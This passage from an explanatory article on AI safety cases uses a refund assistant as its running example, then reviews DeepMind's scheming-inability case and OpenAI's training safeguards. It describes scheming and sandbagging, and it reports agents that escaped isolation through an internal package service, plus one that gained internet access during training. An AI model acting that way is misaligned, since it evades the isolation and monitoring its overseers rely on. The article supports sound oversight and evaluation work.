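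Many events could break the premise that nothing changes, including a faulty batch of kettles, a new returns policy or a silent model update. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases assume engineers can freeze the approved configuration, whereas a company that builds on someone else's model may not control its updates. The shop can record the model version with every decision and run its regression tests after any change, but it can't prove in advance that the next three months will resemble the last three. It therefore needs to monitor this premise for as long as it uses the assistant.

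The premise that only wrong decisions cause harm is easy to overlook. The assistant might correctly approve a refund but reveal another customer's address in its explanation, and a test that counts only decisions would record a success. Engineers try to prevent this by looking for hazards before they design the tests. Dong and colleagues first search the whole system systematically for hazards, then trace each hazard to the components that could cause it, and then set a target for each component.

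Some hazards need a design change rather than a test. If ordinary software blocks everything except the three permitted answers, the assistant can't reveal an address in its explanation. If the assistant decides only claims of up to £100, no single error can cost more than that. Feakins and colleagues complain that many safety cases for advanced AI neglect this kind of evidence and rely on tests shortly before release. They argue that in aviation, a system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds at propellers are only part of the case.

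### How engineers approve a system for a limited setting

A safety claim can be narrow and still be valid. Makers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The maker of a car designed to drive itself on motorways doesn't have to show that it can do so in a city centre, as long as it never drives itself there.

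A limit on how a system is used is more credible when the system itself enforces it, as the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires. The original version, adopted in 2020, let cars drive themselves at up to 60 kilometres an hour on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes. The car has to detect when it is about to leave these conditions and ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop. Regulators can widen the limit as evidence accumulates, and a later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometres an hour.

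The refund form can copy much of this. The server can check the value of an order, the days since purchase and the length of the written reason, and send any claim outside the limits to staff. It can't check whether the reason describes a product fault without another model, which would make its own mistakes. The domain certificate described earlier limits replies instead of judging inputs, but an on-topic reply can still be wrong. The shop will have a stronger safety case if it sets the boundary using facts that ordinary software can check, even if this excludes some claims the assistant could have handled.

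The fallback needs enough capacity. Suppose the shop receives 2,000 claims a week and sends 4 per cent of them, or 80, to staff. If a faulty batch of expensive coffee machines raises that share to 30 per cent, staff will receive 600, and managers will be tempted to raise the £100 limit to clear the queue. A safety case that relies on staff should therefore state how many claims they can handle and what happens when more arrive.

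### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act also ties safety to a stated use. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Because sales material counts, a company that advertises an assistant for "any customer question" can't easily claim a narrower purpose by pointing to a manual that mentions only refunds.

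The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. Such misuse covers uses outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A refund assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk categories, but the shop can apply the same test. It can easily foresee that someone will paste a long letter into the form, or drop a kettle and report that it arrived damaged. Foreseeable misuse may be too rare to show up in a random sample, so the shop should list examples and test them separately.

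A company that changes a system's purpose can take on new legal duties. If the shop began using its refund assistant to judge which customers are creditworthy, the system would become high-risk and the shop would have the legal obligations of a provider. The old tests would be of little use, even if the model and most of the template stayed the same.

### An external review of DeepMind's safety case

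In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addresses scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They argue that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. They conclude from their tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not meet both conditions.

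Six outside reviewers then spent about one day a week on the case for three months, and described their method in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked the logic of every step, built its own description of the system, worked out four routes to severe harm, and wrote three counter-arguments. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for reasons to believe it.

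Many of the gaps the reviewers found concerned the setting. The case does not specify whether "AI model" means the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. It applies to "internal deployment" but does not specify which teams will use the model, for what tasks, or who will oversee them. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a small group of researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. Test results that justify the narrower use might be far too weak for the wider one. The case does not define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

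The case also depends on DeepMind's reasoning that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers reply that a model works faster than an employee and can produce more than people have time to check. They also cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. That fault was accidental, but deliberate sabotage might get past ordinary checks in the same way.

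The reviewers find that the test results moderately support the claim that the model lacked robust stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reach a similar conclusion about its situational awareness.

The reviewers also ask how long the case is supposed to last. Some of the abilities the case says are missing, such as situational awareness, make a model more useful, so DeepMind has commercial reasons to improve them. The reviewers want developers to state how long a case is valid, with measurable boundaries tied to the model version, deployment context and capability level. They also want a list of events that trigger a new evaluation, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a change in deployment scope.

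DeepMind had a small part in the review. Phuong clarified the main claim at the start, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers praised the case for its clear structure and for making its tests public, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was research, the missing hazard analysis matters less, but the vague setting would still limit what anyone could conclude from it.

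### What a model does and what it can do

The refund argument is about how often an assistant fails on the inputs customers send, while DeepMind's argument is about something a model supposedly can't do. Lee and colleagues also list constraint-based and capability-based claims as separate types, though they expect real safety cases to mix them.

Showing that a model rarely does something takes a different test from showing that it can't. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one ordinary request in 10,000. A test with 3,000 ordinary requests has a 74 per cent chance of finding no such response. The model does this in fewer than 0.1 per cent of uses, but it would be false to claim that it can't. To support a claim that a model can't do something, testers have to try hard to make it do so, with better prompts, useful tools, repeated attempts and perhaps further training.

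Fixing the wording makes this mistake more likely. In the JSON experiment described earlier, adding one sentence raised Llama 3 70B's success rate from 40 to 100 per cent. An evaluator who had tried only the original wording might have concluded that the model couldn't do the task reliably. The 40 per cent figure is right for a refund form that uses exactly that wording, but it greatly understates the model's ability.

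Even a serious effort to bring out an ability can fail if the model deliberately underperforms on tests (known as sandbagging). The reviewers note that DeepMind's safety case doesn't rule this out. They add that a model that does nothing suspicious in a test of situational awareness may lack that awareness, or may have it and not act on it.

A sound claim of inability holds whatever users type, so it doesn't require an estimate of how they behave. But it still depends on the system around the model, since new tools or a longer memory can add abilities. That is why the missing system description mattered in DeepMind's case.

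The scale of possible harm also limits what tests of behaviour can establish. Systems that could cause severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, according to the reviewers. Showing this with random tests alone would take about three billion tests without a failure, or 34 years at 10,000 tests an hour. The reviewers would therefore add evidence about the design, the development process and the organisation. A refund desk that can tolerate errors on 0.5 per cent of claims would need far fewer tests.

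### Borrowing a developer's safety case

A company that pays to use another developer's AI model might hope to reuse that developer's safety case. Barrett and colleagues explored this idea with a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. The company wants an AI coding agent to write software for its products, and the researchers started from DeepMind's safety case as a ready-made component.

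The oversight argument did not transfer, and the team withdrew it. They then had to consider how quickly the company could respond after detecting a problem, whether the agent's abilities might grow during the period the claim covered, and what to do about code already inside robots that customers had bought. The exercise was role-play and tested no real agent, but it shows how much of a safety case is specific to one workplace. Barrett and colleagues conclude that customers would benefit from safety cases for the general-purpose models they buy, and that the leading developers do not currently supply them. For now, the refund shop has to base its safety case on its own tests and limits.

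### OpenAI's conditions of use

OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases to training as well as release. Its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well.) The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard. The guidelines partly address the complaint that safety cases for AI come too late, because they apply while developers are still shaping the model.

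*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. A colleague looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

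In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how protections change as more people use a model. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), summarises three stages:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use inside isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work outside isolation | Alignment, automatic classifiers and monitoring |
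| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, automatic classifiers and later investigation |

A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its protections. OpenAI also explains that a model deployed internally can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, and it treats this as a major change in risk. The reviewers wanted this kind of detail from DeepMind. However, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its process for the gravest risks applies to models in external use, and to internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

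The stages allow a far wider range of uses than a refund form does. Once a model is on general release, people keep bringing it new tasks, so OpenAI can't assume a fixed pattern of use and has to rely on protections that work across many patterns.

Incidents at OpenAI show why a safety case should include evidence that the boundaries it relies on work. In July 2026, research agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an internal service for software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet. Their isolation was partly an assumed constraint. In September, another agent gained limited internet access during training. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate 3 minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours.

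OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That figure doesn't include the time people take to decide to give the order, which a safety case would also have to limit.

### Writing a usage claim that can expire

Pan and colleagues recommend a written "reliability case" that lists the events after which engineers must refresh its evidence. They would have it describe the intended users, the expected inputs, the tools, the likely drift in conditions and any hostile use. For the refund form, a claim along these lines could fit on one page:

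| Part of the claim | What the shop could write |
|---|---|
| Scope | With template 12 and the named model version, the assistant wrongly decides fewer than 0.5 per cent of claims on orders of up to £100 |
| Enforcement | The server checks the order number, the value and the length of the reason, and sends everything else to staff |
| Monitoring | Each week, staff decide 200 randomly chosen claims again without seeing the assistant's answers |
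| Thresholds | If two or more of the 200 decisions are wrong, staff take over all claims until they find the cause |
| Expiry | The claim lapses after three months, or earlier if the shop changes the model, template, returns policy or product range |

The threshold of two errors a week is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and catching real changes. If the true error rate stays at the 0.1 per cent seen in the test, chance alone will produce two or more errors in about 1.7 per cent of weeks, or roughly one false alarm a year. If a model update raises the error rate to 2 per cent, the check has a 91 per cent chance of catching it in the first week. With a threshold of one error, the shop would get a false alarm almost every fifth week, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

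Smaller changes take longer to detect. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the point where the claim stops being true, the weekly check has only a 26 per cent chance of raising the alarm, so the shop would wait about four weeks on average. A running total makes such a change easier to detect. Over 13 weeks staff will check 2,600 decisions, and they should expect about 13 errors at a rate of 0.5 per cent but only 2 or 3 at 0.1 per cent.

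When the claim lapses, the shop can use these checks to renew it. Three errors in 2,600 decisions would put the error rate below 0.30 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound is slightly weaker than the original 0.26 per cent, but the evidence for it comes from claims that customers sent while the assistant was in use.
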